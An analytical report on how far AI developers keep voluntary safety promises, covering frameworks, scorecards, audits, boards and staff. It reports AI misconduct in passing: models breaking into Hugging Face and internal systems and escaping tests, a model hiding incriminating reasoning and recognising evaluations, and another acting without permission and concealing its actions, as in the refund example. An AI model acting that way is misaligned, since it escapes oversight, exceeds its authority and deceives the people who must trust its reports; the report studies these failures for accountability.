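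OpenAI had other reasons to be careful, though. It gave the Hugging Face attack as one of two causes of the slowdown, and the two-week pause in training probably began before the company reached its conclusion about Astra. Its agents had already breached its internal systems, as Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) noted, so it also needed better containment to protect itself. Legal exposure may have mattered too. In May, OpenAI (2026) had published a document explaining how its safety practices fit Californian and European law, so ignoring its own threshold three months later would have been risky.

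The framework probably explains the special restrictions on Astra, while the attack explains most of the rest. The framework may also have helped by giving OpenAI's staff a definition to test against. Without one, they might have spent August arguing about how much hacking ability was too much.

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that businesses got it first, and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI kept the most advanced hacking features for a small group of testers. OpenAI described Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised tasks. But the newsletter Transformer pointed to OpenAI's own findings that Astra was much harder to monitor than earlier models, could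 alter its visible reasoning to hide incriminating information, and often recognised that it was being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would in ordinary use.

The framework gave no way to settle whether 27 days of work was enough. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but OpenAI's leaders, overseen by a board committee, can reject its advice. The leaders also judge when they have "sufficiently" reduced a risk. The threshold made OpenAI slow down, but the people who wanted to release Astra still decided when to end the slowdown.

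### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the next version of the same model, which it had planned to launch in October in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. In *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, Zeff (2026) reported for the *Wall Street Journal* that the new version was better than its predecessor at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, but less honest about which actions it had taken. It was also more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

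Suppose a shop owner asks such a model to draft an email offering a customer a refund. The model might also log in to the shop's payment service, send the refund, and then report only that it had drafted the email.

OpenAI researchers raised these concerns during internal testing, and Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, publicly explained the decision. OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Jain described problems with honesty and obedience, which are not among the dangerous abilities, such as hacking or help with biological weapons, for which the Preparedness Framework sets thresholds. Managers therefore seem to have used their own judgement about how reliable a product should be.

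The decision also suited OpenAI's commercial interests. Few businesses want an agent that spends their money without permission and conceals it. OpenAI could keep selling GPT-6 Astra, which did better on both counts, so it lost an upgrade but not its main product. It had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by the time Mowshowitz wrote *AI #195* in November. The decision also fitted OpenAI's public position. About two weeks earlier, OpenAI had decided to delay its stock market flotation, and Altman and Amodei had both called for slower AI development (Huo, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down*).

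The decision may still have been sincere. OpenAI gave up a launch that was days or weeks away, and Zeff called it a rare case of a major developer abandoning a release over safety. But the contrast with the employees' emails is hard to explain by any written promise, because OpenAI's published framework apparently stayed the same between the two decisions. Executives, however, had learned from the Hugging Face attack how expensive a badly controlled model could be.

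### How Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic faced a harder commercial choice with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, because the model's unusual skill at attacking software was both valuable and dangerous. The skill that could help a bank find and fix holes in its own systems could also help a criminal steal money through them. Anthropic therefore withheld the model from general release and gave it to selected organisations to secure their software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. MacRumors (2026) named Apple as one of the partners.

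Outside evidence partly supports the caution. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), a review of the public evidence by the research organisation Epoch AI, found that the ability to exploit flaws had made a real jump, about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its main written promise, probably did not require the restriction, because none of the policy's thresholds that year covered cyberattacks. Two months earlier, Anthropic had also dropped its general commitment to pause. Its managers held back the model even though the policy would apparently have let them sell it, which is some evidence that they took the danger seriously. It also means that the policy would not have stopped them if they had decided to sell it.

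Anthropic gave up about two months of wider sales because of the restriction. On 9 June it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. During those two months, large companies tried out Mythos, and Anthropic got a good deal of attention as the developer of a model too dangerous to sell to everyone. It also avoided the lawsuits and political anger that might have followed if criminals had used Mythos against a hospital. A company that cared only about profit might well have restricted the model too, though perhaps for a shorter time.

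### Withholding a model but using it inside the company

A developer can withhold a model from the public while its own staff and AI agents use it every day. In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these stronger models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest models. Some wanted training to stop, while others thought the problems were fixable. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

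That would satisfy almost any promise about release, but it might leave much of the danger in place. One of the models that broke into Hugging Face was a "more capable pre-release model", MacRumors noted. It did so during an internal test, so no rule about when to release it could have protected Hugging Face. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and Jain made a similar point when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Ray reported that she wanted OpenAI's work on models to be safe inside the company as well as at release, though the decision she was explaining was about shipping.

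A company that withholds a model from release also gives up less than it seems to. It loses sales, but its researchers can still use the model to build the next one, and its rivals cannot study it. If AI does a growing share of AI research, those benefits could be worth more than a few months of subscription revenue. The public is worse off, because outside researchers cannot examine the model.

OpenAI's framework covers part of this gap because it requires safeguards during development for a model at the Critical threshold. But a model at the High threshold can also do serious damage, as Hugging Face found. Anthropic's promised 14-day wait applies directly to internal use, but it covers only research on making models more capable.

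### The five decisions side by side

| Decision | Did a written promise require caution? | Cost of the choice | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google releases Gemini 2.5 Pro before its safety report (March 2025) | Yes, but with no deadline | Bad publicity | Competition |
| OpenAI executives decline to add monitoring (months before July 2026) | Probably not | Possibly the Hugging Face attack and the delays after it | Release schedule |
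| OpenAI slows work on Astra (August 2026) | Yes | Paused research and extra computing | The written threshold and the recent attack |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September 2026) | No clear threshold | An October launch | Managers' judgement and product quality |
| Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Probably not | About two months of wider sales | Managers' judgement, with some commercial benefit |

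These five cases, three cautious and two hasty, can't show how often companies are careful, because they are not a random sample. Companies like to announce their own restraint, and OpenAI gave the news of the Astra slowdown to Axios first. Haste usually becomes public when an employee leaks it, a model causes damage, or someone notices a missing document. Developers that quietly wait another week for a test result, or quietly skip the test, make no news. Three of the five cases also come from OpenAI, which has disclosed more incidents than its rivals and attracted more scrutiny. To estimate how often companies keep their word, researchers have to check many companies against the same list of promises, including those nobody has complained about.

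## How far have companies kept their promises?

By the end of 2024, the average signatory of the White House commitments had published evidence of doing about half of what it promised. By mid-2026, 12 of the 20 companies that signed the Seoul commitments had published the safety framework they had promised. Both figures cover every signatory, but researchers mostly see what companies choose to disclose, and we can't tell from either figure what the companies would have done without signing.

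### How a promise becomes a score

Many promises are too broad to mark as kept or broken, so researchers break them into narrower questions, decide what would count as a yes, and look for evidence. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) did this for all 16 signatories in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*. They drew 30 yes-or-no indicators from the wording of the eight commitments. They then searched only each company's own publications up to 31 December 2024, excluding leaks, news reports and outside analysis. A company got a point for each indicator if they found enough evidence. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

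Take the second commitment, in which companies promised to share information with each other and with governments about safety risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. Wang and colleagues turned it into four indicators:

| Indicator | Companies that passed |
|---|---|
| Shares information with other companies | 9 of 16 |
| Shares information with governments | 2 of 16 |
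| Belongs to a forum or mechanism for sharing information | 16 of 16 |
| That forum or mechanism shares information about risks | 7 of 16 |

The companies earned 34 points out of a possible 64, which gives an average of 53% for this commitment.

All 16 companies belonged to a forum because they had joined the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, which a federal agency set up. The researchers did not count membership as sharing information with the government, because they found no evidence that companies handed over anything non-public through it. OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information because they had agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models directly. With no change in any company's behavior, all 16 would have passed if membership had counted, and the average would have been 75%.

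### What the White House signatories could show

The companies' mean score across all eight commitments was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, followed by Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, which all scored above 70%. Apple scored lowest, with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

Companies scored worst on guarding model weights, with an average of 17% and zero for 11 of the 16. The researchers looked for evidence of cybersecurity practices, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on staff access to the weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each satisfied two of the three, and only Anthropic described an insider-threat programme.

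The 11 companies may still have protected their weights. A company has good reason not to tell thieves how its defences work, and some signatories hardly develop models. But each of the three indicators was passed by at least one company, so the others could probably have disclosed something without much risk.

Watermarking had the highest average score, 92%, but many signatories passed automatically because they make no models that generate audio or images. A company could earn four points this way, as many as Apple earned on all 30 indicators. The eight signatories that do make such models still averaged 84%.

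Companies also did well on promises that suited their marketing, such as reporting what their models could do, which every signatory did. But no signatory met the indicator for helping citizens understand the technology, and only OpenAI and Anthropic had red-teamed their models for all the kinds of risk listed in the commitments.

### What safety frameworks contain

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examines the promises themselves. It rates 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, measures and reduces risks, and how it decides who is responsible. In an earlier round of ratings by SaferAI, the non-profit behind the study, 0% meant that a framework did not mention a practice and 100% meant exemplary treatment, according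 to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025).

Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues acknowledged that low scores may be natural in such a young field, whereas aviation has had decades to develop its methods. But they also calculated that a company would score 54% if it matched the best existing practice among its peers on each criterion, so companies can't easily dismiss that standard as unrealistic.

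The gap was widest on governance, where the median score was 20% but the best existing practices combined would have earned 75%. Seven of the 12 frameworks scored zero on internal audit. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and described risks as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving measurable definitions.

These scores measure what a framework contains, and a company may not follow its own framework. A developer that promises quarterly audits but never hires an auditor would score higher than one that has regular audits but doesn't mention them in its framework. Stelling and colleagues list this as a limitation of their study. The contents still matter for compliance, because nobody can establish whether a company broke a promise that it "may consider" pausing.

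The scores also apply to the frameworks as they stood in 2025. Anthropic received its 34% before it rewrote its framework in February 2026, and SaferAI has since updated its ratings.

### Which Seoul signatories have published nothing?

One of the Seoul promises is easy to check, because each company's safety framework was due by the French summit of February 2025.

Eight of the 20 signatories had still not published one, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, reported in June 2026. They were then about 16 months late. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated tracker, has the names:

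- **Published:** Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI.
- **Not published:** 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI.
- **Published something narrower:** IBM, which summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung, which published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

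AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists 16 of these companies as having signed at the summit. Ten of those 16 have published a framework, as have two of the four that joined later. None of the three Chinese signatories (01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI) has published one.

Reports have differed even on this count. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) listed a framework from Zhipu (now Z.ai) as published and partly implemented, but the July edition of the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists it as unpublished. The institute may have corrected a mistake or become stricter about what counts as a framework.

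Companies also promised in Seoul to set thresholds and act on them, and publishing a framework doesn't show that they have done so. xAI has published one, for example, but the institute found no procedure in it that ties deployment decisions to whether a threshold has been crossed. The institute called xAI's thresholds "effectively non-binding".

### How companies were doing in 2026

The Future of Life Institute asked seven outside experts to grade nine companies for its index, using 37 indicators and evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. The grades follow the American university scale, where an A is worth 4 points, a C 2 and an F 0. Scores for the previous edition come from the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

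| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Signed in Seoul? | Published a framework? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | Yes | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | No | No |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | No | No |
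| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 | Yes | No |

Seven of the eight companies in both editions of the index scored lower in the second, though the top three companies' scores hardly changed. Part of the drop may come from changes to the index, which gained a panel member and two indicators, one on safety incidents and one on military use.

The index also measures more than whether companies keep their promises. A company can lose marks for not doing something it never promised, such as endorsing an October 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. The institute, which campaigns on AI risk, chose the indicators, but the experts did the grading.

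Some of the evidence behind the grades concerns particular promises. The institute concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause. OpenAI disclosed that external evaluators had finished testing a model only after "some period of broad internal use", though that may be compatible with a promise to test before release.

Companies made progress on sharing information, at least in what they agreed to do. In 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed an agreement to tell each other about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The forum said in February 2026 that its members had shared such information, but did not disclose which companies had done so or what kinds of incident they had discussed. OpenAI told the institute that it had no written requirement to notify any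 outside body of a serious incident.

The index is the most recent broad comparison of these companies, but its evidence predates the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's decisions about Astra, and the White House Accord.

### Where the scores can mislead

Researchers who rely on public evidence often have to give a company a failing grade when it discloses nothing. Zhang and colleagues note reports that DeepSeek tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability but did not publish the results. DeepSeek got an F for risk assessment in the 2026 index. If the reports are right, it did at least some risk assessment but got no credit for it.

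xAI's record is another example. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute described xAI's framework as substantially implemented, on the basis of the company's answers to a survey. In 2026, xAI didn't answer the survey, and the Future of Life Institute described implementation as "in progress". Perhaps xAI did abandon some safeguards, but the change may simply reflect the missing survey.

Scoring silence as failure is fair when a company promised to publish something, but it is harder to defend for most of the White House commitments, because only one of the eight included a promise of public reports. Wang and colleagues replied that companies which make high-profile promises should expect people to judge them on public evidence. That is a reasonable standard of accountability, but it means that a score of 53% is not an estimate of the share of promises companies kept.

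The true figure could also be lower. Researchers generally have to rely on what companies publish about themselves, and companies rarely publish their own lapses. OpenAI's website in early 2026 did not mention that two employees had warned executives about poor monitoring. Anthropic's list of how it meets its voluntary commitments, updated in July 2026, mentions the February revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy but not the pause commitment that the revision removed.

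Vague promises are also hard to assess because researchers have to invent the standard themselves. The White House signatories promised to work on "advancing privacy" and "protecting children", and almost any company can point to something it has done for either. Wang and colleagues gave Meta a point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse. They credited constructive steps regardless of what else a company did, and questioned whether such broad commitments mean much.

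Yes-or-no scoring also leaves out timing and importance. A safety report published a month after release can earn the same point as one published beforehand, so Google's delay with its Gemini 2.5 Pro report might not have lowered its score. Because every indicator counts equally, a company could make up for having no programme against insider threats by reporting its model's capabilities.

### Would companies have done it anyway?

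A company can keep a promise by doing what it would have done anyway. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published detailed safety policies before the Seoul summit. The Seoul pledge could therefore have prompted at most nine of the 12 published frameworks.

The pledge probably prompted some companies to publish frameworks. Several, including Meta, published their first in February 2025, just as the deadline arrived, and that timing is unlikely to be a coincidence. It is harder to credit the pledge for later revisions, because Californian and European rules had also begun to call for such frameworks.

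The White House scores are harder to interpret. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed in September. The extra two months probably made little difference, since both groups had more than 15 months before the cut-off. Wang and colleagues suggested that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better.

Six of those seven early signatories also belonged to the Frontier Model Forum. The exception, Inflection, scored 37%, below the average for the companies that signed later. One company is weak evidence, but its score fits the idea that the kind of company matters more than when it signed.

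Signing in Seoul doesn't reliably predict good performance either. Z.ai signed and Alibaba Cloud did not, yet their 2026 index scores are almost identical. Mistral signed but scored below both Alibaba and DeepSeek, the two companies that had not. However, Alibaba and DeepSeek are imperfect examples of companies without a pledge, because Zhang and colleagues report that both signed a separate set of Chinese safety commitments in December 2024.

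To find out whether a pledge changed conduct, researchers would need to score signatories and similar non-signatories before and after the signing. Suppose the signatories' average score rose from 40% to 70% while the non-signatories' rose from 30% to 50%. Both groups gained at least 20 points, perhaps because customers had started asking about safety. The pledge could explain only the signatories' extra 10 points, and only if both groups would otherwise have improved by the same amount.

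It is hard to tell whether the 2023 commitments changed what companies did. Nearly all the leading American developers signed them, which leaves few similar companies for comparison, and Wang and colleagues scored each company only once, so their scores can't show change over time. The researchers recommended that future charters require companies to report, perhaps six months after signing, what they did for each commitment and what they changed because of it.

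The White House Accord is a better test of whether signing changes what companies do, because Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, which allows a comparison, and a researcher can check whether a company has an external auditor. The 2026 index gives a baseline for the five model developers that signed, since its evidence predates the accord by nearly four months. Anthropic had already committed to outside audits by then, so an auditor there would be weak evidence that the accord had any effect. A new formal audit at Google DeepMind, which had none, would be stronger evidence.

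Someone would also have to record what Microsoft and Amazon were doing in September 2026, because the index did not grade them. Amazon is the better comparison because Microsoft accepted a form of outside evaluation when it signed the Paris Call. If Google appointed an auditor within a year and Amazon didn't, the accord would be a plausible reason. If both did, it would be hard to tell whether the accord had made no difference or had changed the behaviour of companies that never signed it.

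## What can a charter do to a signatory that breaks it?

A poor score from researchers doesn't harm a company unless somebody acts on it. Neither the White House Accord nor the Paris Call contains a penalty, so any consequences have to come from the company's board and staff, its investors and customers, or the other signatories. These groups have sometimes changed what a company did, but usually on a narrow matter that they could check themselves.

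### From a breach to a cost

A company faces consequences for breaking a promise only under four conditions. The promise has to be clear enough for people to agree that the company broke it. Someone has to detect the breach and report it to someone independent of the managers responsible. Someone then has to impose a penalty, such as blocking a release, dismissing an executive or cancelling a contract.

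Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer can earn an extra $300 million by skipping a promised test. There is an 80% chance that the charter clearly covers the test, a 50% chance that an auditor notices the omission, and a 50% chance that the auditor's finding reaches someone independent. If all three happen, the developer loses $1 billion of business. The chance of that is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 20%, so the expected loss is $200 million, and the developer gains $100 million on average by skipping the test.

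A better auditor, who noticed 90% of omissions, would raise the expected cost to $360 million, so the developer would do better to run the test. But if nobody were willing to impose a cost, even a perfect auditor would make no difference.

### The White House Accord's deadlines

The accord had no dates when the six companies signed it in September 2026, and Duball noted that the White House announced no way to enforce it. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the administration then set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which adopted its own charter in October. The task force met the signatories on 3 December and agreed deadlines with them. SpaceX took part for its AI business, xAI.

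*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists five commitments from the White House's statement. The last column below is an assessment of how easily an outsider could check each one.

| Deadline | Commitment | Could an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Only if the company describes the team |
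| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Only if the company or the auditor announces it |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Yes |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Only if the company publishes them |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to get a committee of independent directors to meet and check that the company is keeping to the accord | Only if the company discloses the meeting |

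The dates are an improvement, because a journalist can now ask each company on 1 January whether it has an auditor. But a company without one would owe no fine. The auditors also have no deadline for their reports, as Stan pointed out. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December, receive the first report two years later, and still have met every date in the table.

The wording on the board committee is weaker than some reports suggested. IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese news report, described a promise to set up independent committees by 31 January. The White House said each company "will aim to have" its committee meet by then, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. A company that aimed for January but whose committee met in June would not clearly have broken its word.

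The order of the dates is also odd. Companies have to hire their auditors a month before they need to have minimum standards for the auditors to check. The board committees may meet on the day the standards take effect, when there is little compliance to review, so the first meetings will probably be about whether the arrangements exist. Only later meetings could consider whether the arrangements work.

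It is also unclear what the controls should monitor. The companies agreed to monitor their models' alignment around "critical areas", but IT之家 noted that nobody had fully defined these. The accord mentions cyber, biological and chemical risks, but a company could reasonably argue that its auditor need not examine others, such as a model's ability to manipulate the company's staff.

The statement of 3 December also changed the accord's requirement that companies ensure models did not hack or access technical systems in "unintended" ways, replacing that word with "unexpected". This may just be careless drafting, but the new wording might not cover repeated failures. A developer whose models have already escaped from several tests could hardly call another escape unexpected, even if it was unintended.

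### Who controls the auditor?

The accord depends heavily on external auditors because few other outsiders can inspect a frontier model closely. Trump told reporters at the signing that it was "very hard" for someone to come in and examine such complex models, Duball reported. A company's own staff can examine them but may not want to embarrass their employer.

An auditor can have the same problem if the company chooses and pays for the audit. Suppose an evaluation firm has five AI developers as clients. If it writes a damning report on one and that developer hires someone else next year, the firm may lose a fifth of its income. The other four will also notice the report and may leave too. Even an honest firm could respond to this pressure by describing a serious problem in milder words.

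It would help if the board committee, rather than the executives who run the controls, hired and dismissed the auditor. Under the accord, the auditor reports to that committee, but each company can decide who hires it. An evaluator could also refuse payment from the AI companies it evaluates, as METR has in the past, although METR still needed their permission to see unreleased models.

The choice of what to audit may matter even more. Wheeler (2026) objected in a Brookings Institution commentary, *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, that the accord lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. For example, a developer could ask its auditor to check the alarms on models awaiting release, but not those on models that only its researchers use. It could then truthfully announce that an independent auditor had found its alarms working, even if an internal model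 had escaped the week before.

In the most detailed criticism of the audits, *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026), chief executive of the cybersecurity assessment firm Schellman, argued that the accord does not define who is qualified to audit a developer, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. For example, one might hire the firm that designed its controls to judge whether they work.

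Desai wants auditors to have minimum qualifications, disclose their commercial relationships before starting, use defined criteria, and have their own work independently checked. Her firm sells accredited AI audits, so these rules would probably bring it business and keep out some cheaper competitors. But she is right about the gap, which the December deadlines did not fill.

Good auditors may also be hard to find. Desai noted that an audit needs both technical evaluators, who understand how models behave, and professional auditors, who know how to test a company's controls and weigh its evidence. She welcomed a new service from the accountants' body AICPA and the certifier AIUC, which combines an established type of security audit with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. The accord sets no such schedule, though a model can change a great deal between annual audits.

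Finally, the accord requires the auditor to report to the board committee, but not to customers, the government or the other signatories. A company could receive a terrible report, promise to fix the problem, and say nothing in public. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a full description of a weakness can help people exploit it. But the company could at least publish who did the audit, what it covered, and whether any serious problems remained.

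### Can a board overrule the chief executive?

A board committee can impose serious consequences if it wants to, by pressing the full board to delay a model, cut executives' pay or replace the chief executive. The accord also requires the committee to hear directly from the staff who run the safety controls. If the two OpenAI employees who warned executives about monitoring had been among such staff, their concerns should have reached directors as well as the executives who wanted to keep to the release schedule.

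Directors' independence depends partly on who can remove them. Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, so a director who blocked an important model could lose their seat at the next election. Directors usually count as formally independent if they have no job or major business with the company, but that doesn't remove this pressure.

OpenAI's board tested its power to remove the company's chief executive in November 2023, when it dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire them. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

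OpenAI's directors had the legal power to remove Altman and no financial stake in keeping him, but they could not make their decision last once the staff and the main investor opposed it. A law firm that later reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI concluded that concerns about product safety had not caused it, but a committee that tried to stop a profitable release for safety reasons might face the same opposition.

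OpenAI did later change its governance, announcing in September 2024 that a board safety committee could delay a model's release until OpenAI had dealt with the committee's concerns. OpenAI therefore had something like the accord's fourth layer well before its executives dismissed the warnings about monitoring. It is unclear whether those warnings reached the committee, which is a good reason to let staff report to it directly.

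### What happens after the Paris Call?

The Paris signatories promised more than the White House signatories but set up fewer ways to check whether they keep their promises. The text published by Government.nl has no deadline, review meeting or penalty, though it contains several follow-up plans, some firmer than others.

The firmest plan is for a public repository, which signatories agreed to create for their non-sensitive evaluation findings. It could include stress-test results and red-team methods. If a developer published results for four models but not a fifth, outsiders would notice the gap and could ask why. Signatories also recognised the role of an existing international network for AI measurement and evaluation in making results from different countries comparable.

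The wording on incidents is much weaker. Signatories "recognize the value" of sharing timely information on serious incidents, and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". If a signatory's model broke into a hospital's network, the company would not have promised to tell any particular body by any particular time.

Stanciuc reported that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thought the declaration lacked enforcement power, and noted that the signatories had not agreed on shared limits on risk. Each developer therefore decides for itself what is too dangerous to release. French President Emmanuel Macron, who hosted the meeting, was more optimistic. In a post on the day of the signing, he described an ambition to make AI a form of progress for all, with safety guaranteed "par l'engagement de chacun" (by everyone's commitment).

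CeSIA's criticism describes the text fairly, but the declaration was only a day old when Stanciuc reported it. The White House Accord also had no dates at first, and gained them after about nine weeks. However, the White House had a task force whose job included following up. The Paris signatories created no equivalent body, so a government will probably have to take the initiative. Britain may do so, since Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026) reported that Britain wanted to take international AI standards to the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

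| | White House Accord | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Is a breach defined? | Partly: the four layers are clear, but the "critical areas" are not | Partly: signatories promised disclosure and shutdown mechanisms, but no shared risk limits |
| Who would detect it? | An internal team and an external auditor | Independent evaluators "where appropriate", and national authorities that have set standards |
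| Who would hear about it? | An independent committee of the company's board | The public, for non-sensitive evaluation results; no fixed recipient for incidents |
| What would it cost? | No penalty | No penalty in the text, though national law may add one |

### Staff who speak up or leave

Employees are most likely to know about a breach, and AI developers find good researchers hard to replace. Staff can object internally, warn a regulator or journalist, sign a public letter, or resign. Events at OpenAI in 2023 suggest that staff can overrule a board if nearly all of them act together. But those employees were trying to bring back a chief executive, and staff rarely agree as widely about safety.

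The largest recent action was an open letter dated 28 July 2026. According to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), all 1,134 signatories worked at companies building frontier models, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. They warned that automated AI research could speed up progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" such research.

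The letter asked the government to act and was not really a protest against the signatories' employers. Amodei signed it, along with several other Anthropic co-founders and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI unit. It did not accuse any company of breaking a promise or threaten that anyone would stop work. That probably made it easier to sign, but it also meant that a company could ignore it without losing staff.

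It is hard to tell whether the letter changed anything. Duball described developers' calls to pace frontier AI, along with a series of security incidents, as part of the pressure that preceded the White House meeting, but the resulting accord contains no promise to slow down. Anthropic later promised to wait 14 days after training each frontier model, which does address the letter's subject. But its chief executive had signed the letter, so staff pressure may have had little to do with that promise.

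Resigning in protest demands a greater personal sacrifice. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, the Center for AI Safety reported in *AISN #81*. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left OpenAI and called its culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

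Public attention to AI risk rose sharply after Coxon's resignation, but neither departure clearly changed what a company did. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra within weeks of Coxon leaving its rival, but the test results are a much more likely reason. Unlike a letter, a resignation also removes someone who objected and could have noticed the next breach, and the company may replace them with someone less inclined to complain.

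Employees had clearer success in 2024 on a narrower matter, OpenAI's exit agreements. Vox revealed that departing employees could lose their vested shares if they refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company. Altman apologised, and within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not take their shares and released most of them from the promise. The employees had documents that proved what OpenAI had done, and the company could fix the problem without delaying a product.

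Without whistleblower protection, an employee who reports a breach may lose a career and a great deal of money. In the Paris Call, governments promised secure, confidential channels for employees to report systemic risks without fear of retaliation. The companies only recognised the importance of reporting lines that protect their researchers. A government channel is probably safer for an employee than a company one, but it helps only if the official who receives the report can act on it. If no law requires a promised test, the official may have to tell the employee that skipping it was legal.

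### Investors and customers

Investors can refuse to fund a developer, sell their shares or vote against its directors. Microsoft helped reverse a decision by OpenAI's board in five days just by offering jobs to OpenAI's staff. But Microsoft used its influence to keep OpenAI's leadership and business intact, and investors would often have the same reason to oppose a costly delay for safety.

Recent events don't suggest that investors penalise safety failures heavily. On 29 September 2026, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed their employees' warnings. Basu noted that OpenAI was then reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in private funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Anthropic's leaked share prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

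Altman said that OpenAI would delay its stock market flotation until it could "make confident safety decisions". The company announced this itself, and investors were not punishing it. If anything, the delay suggests that Altman expected a stock market listing to make those decisions harder. Investors might care more if a safety failure threatened profits directly, for example by shutting down a developer's research for months, as the Hugging Face attack partly did. But they would be reacting to the damage, so a broken promise that caused none would probably not affect the share price.

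Customers can be more demanding because they can take their business elsewhere. A bank choosing between two models could ask who audited each developer, which safeguards the auditor examined and what the audit left out, as Desai recommends. The bank could also require an annual audit in its contract, which would give it a remedy that the charter does not provide.

A signatory's customers can react quickly. In June 2024, artists and designers objected to new terms of use at Adobe, which had signed the White House commitments. The terms seemed to let the company train AI on their work, and some threatened to cancel their subscriptions. Within about two weeks, Adobe rewrote the terms to rule this out. It said it had never trained its image generator on customers' work, so the protest may have changed its written promise more than its behaviour.

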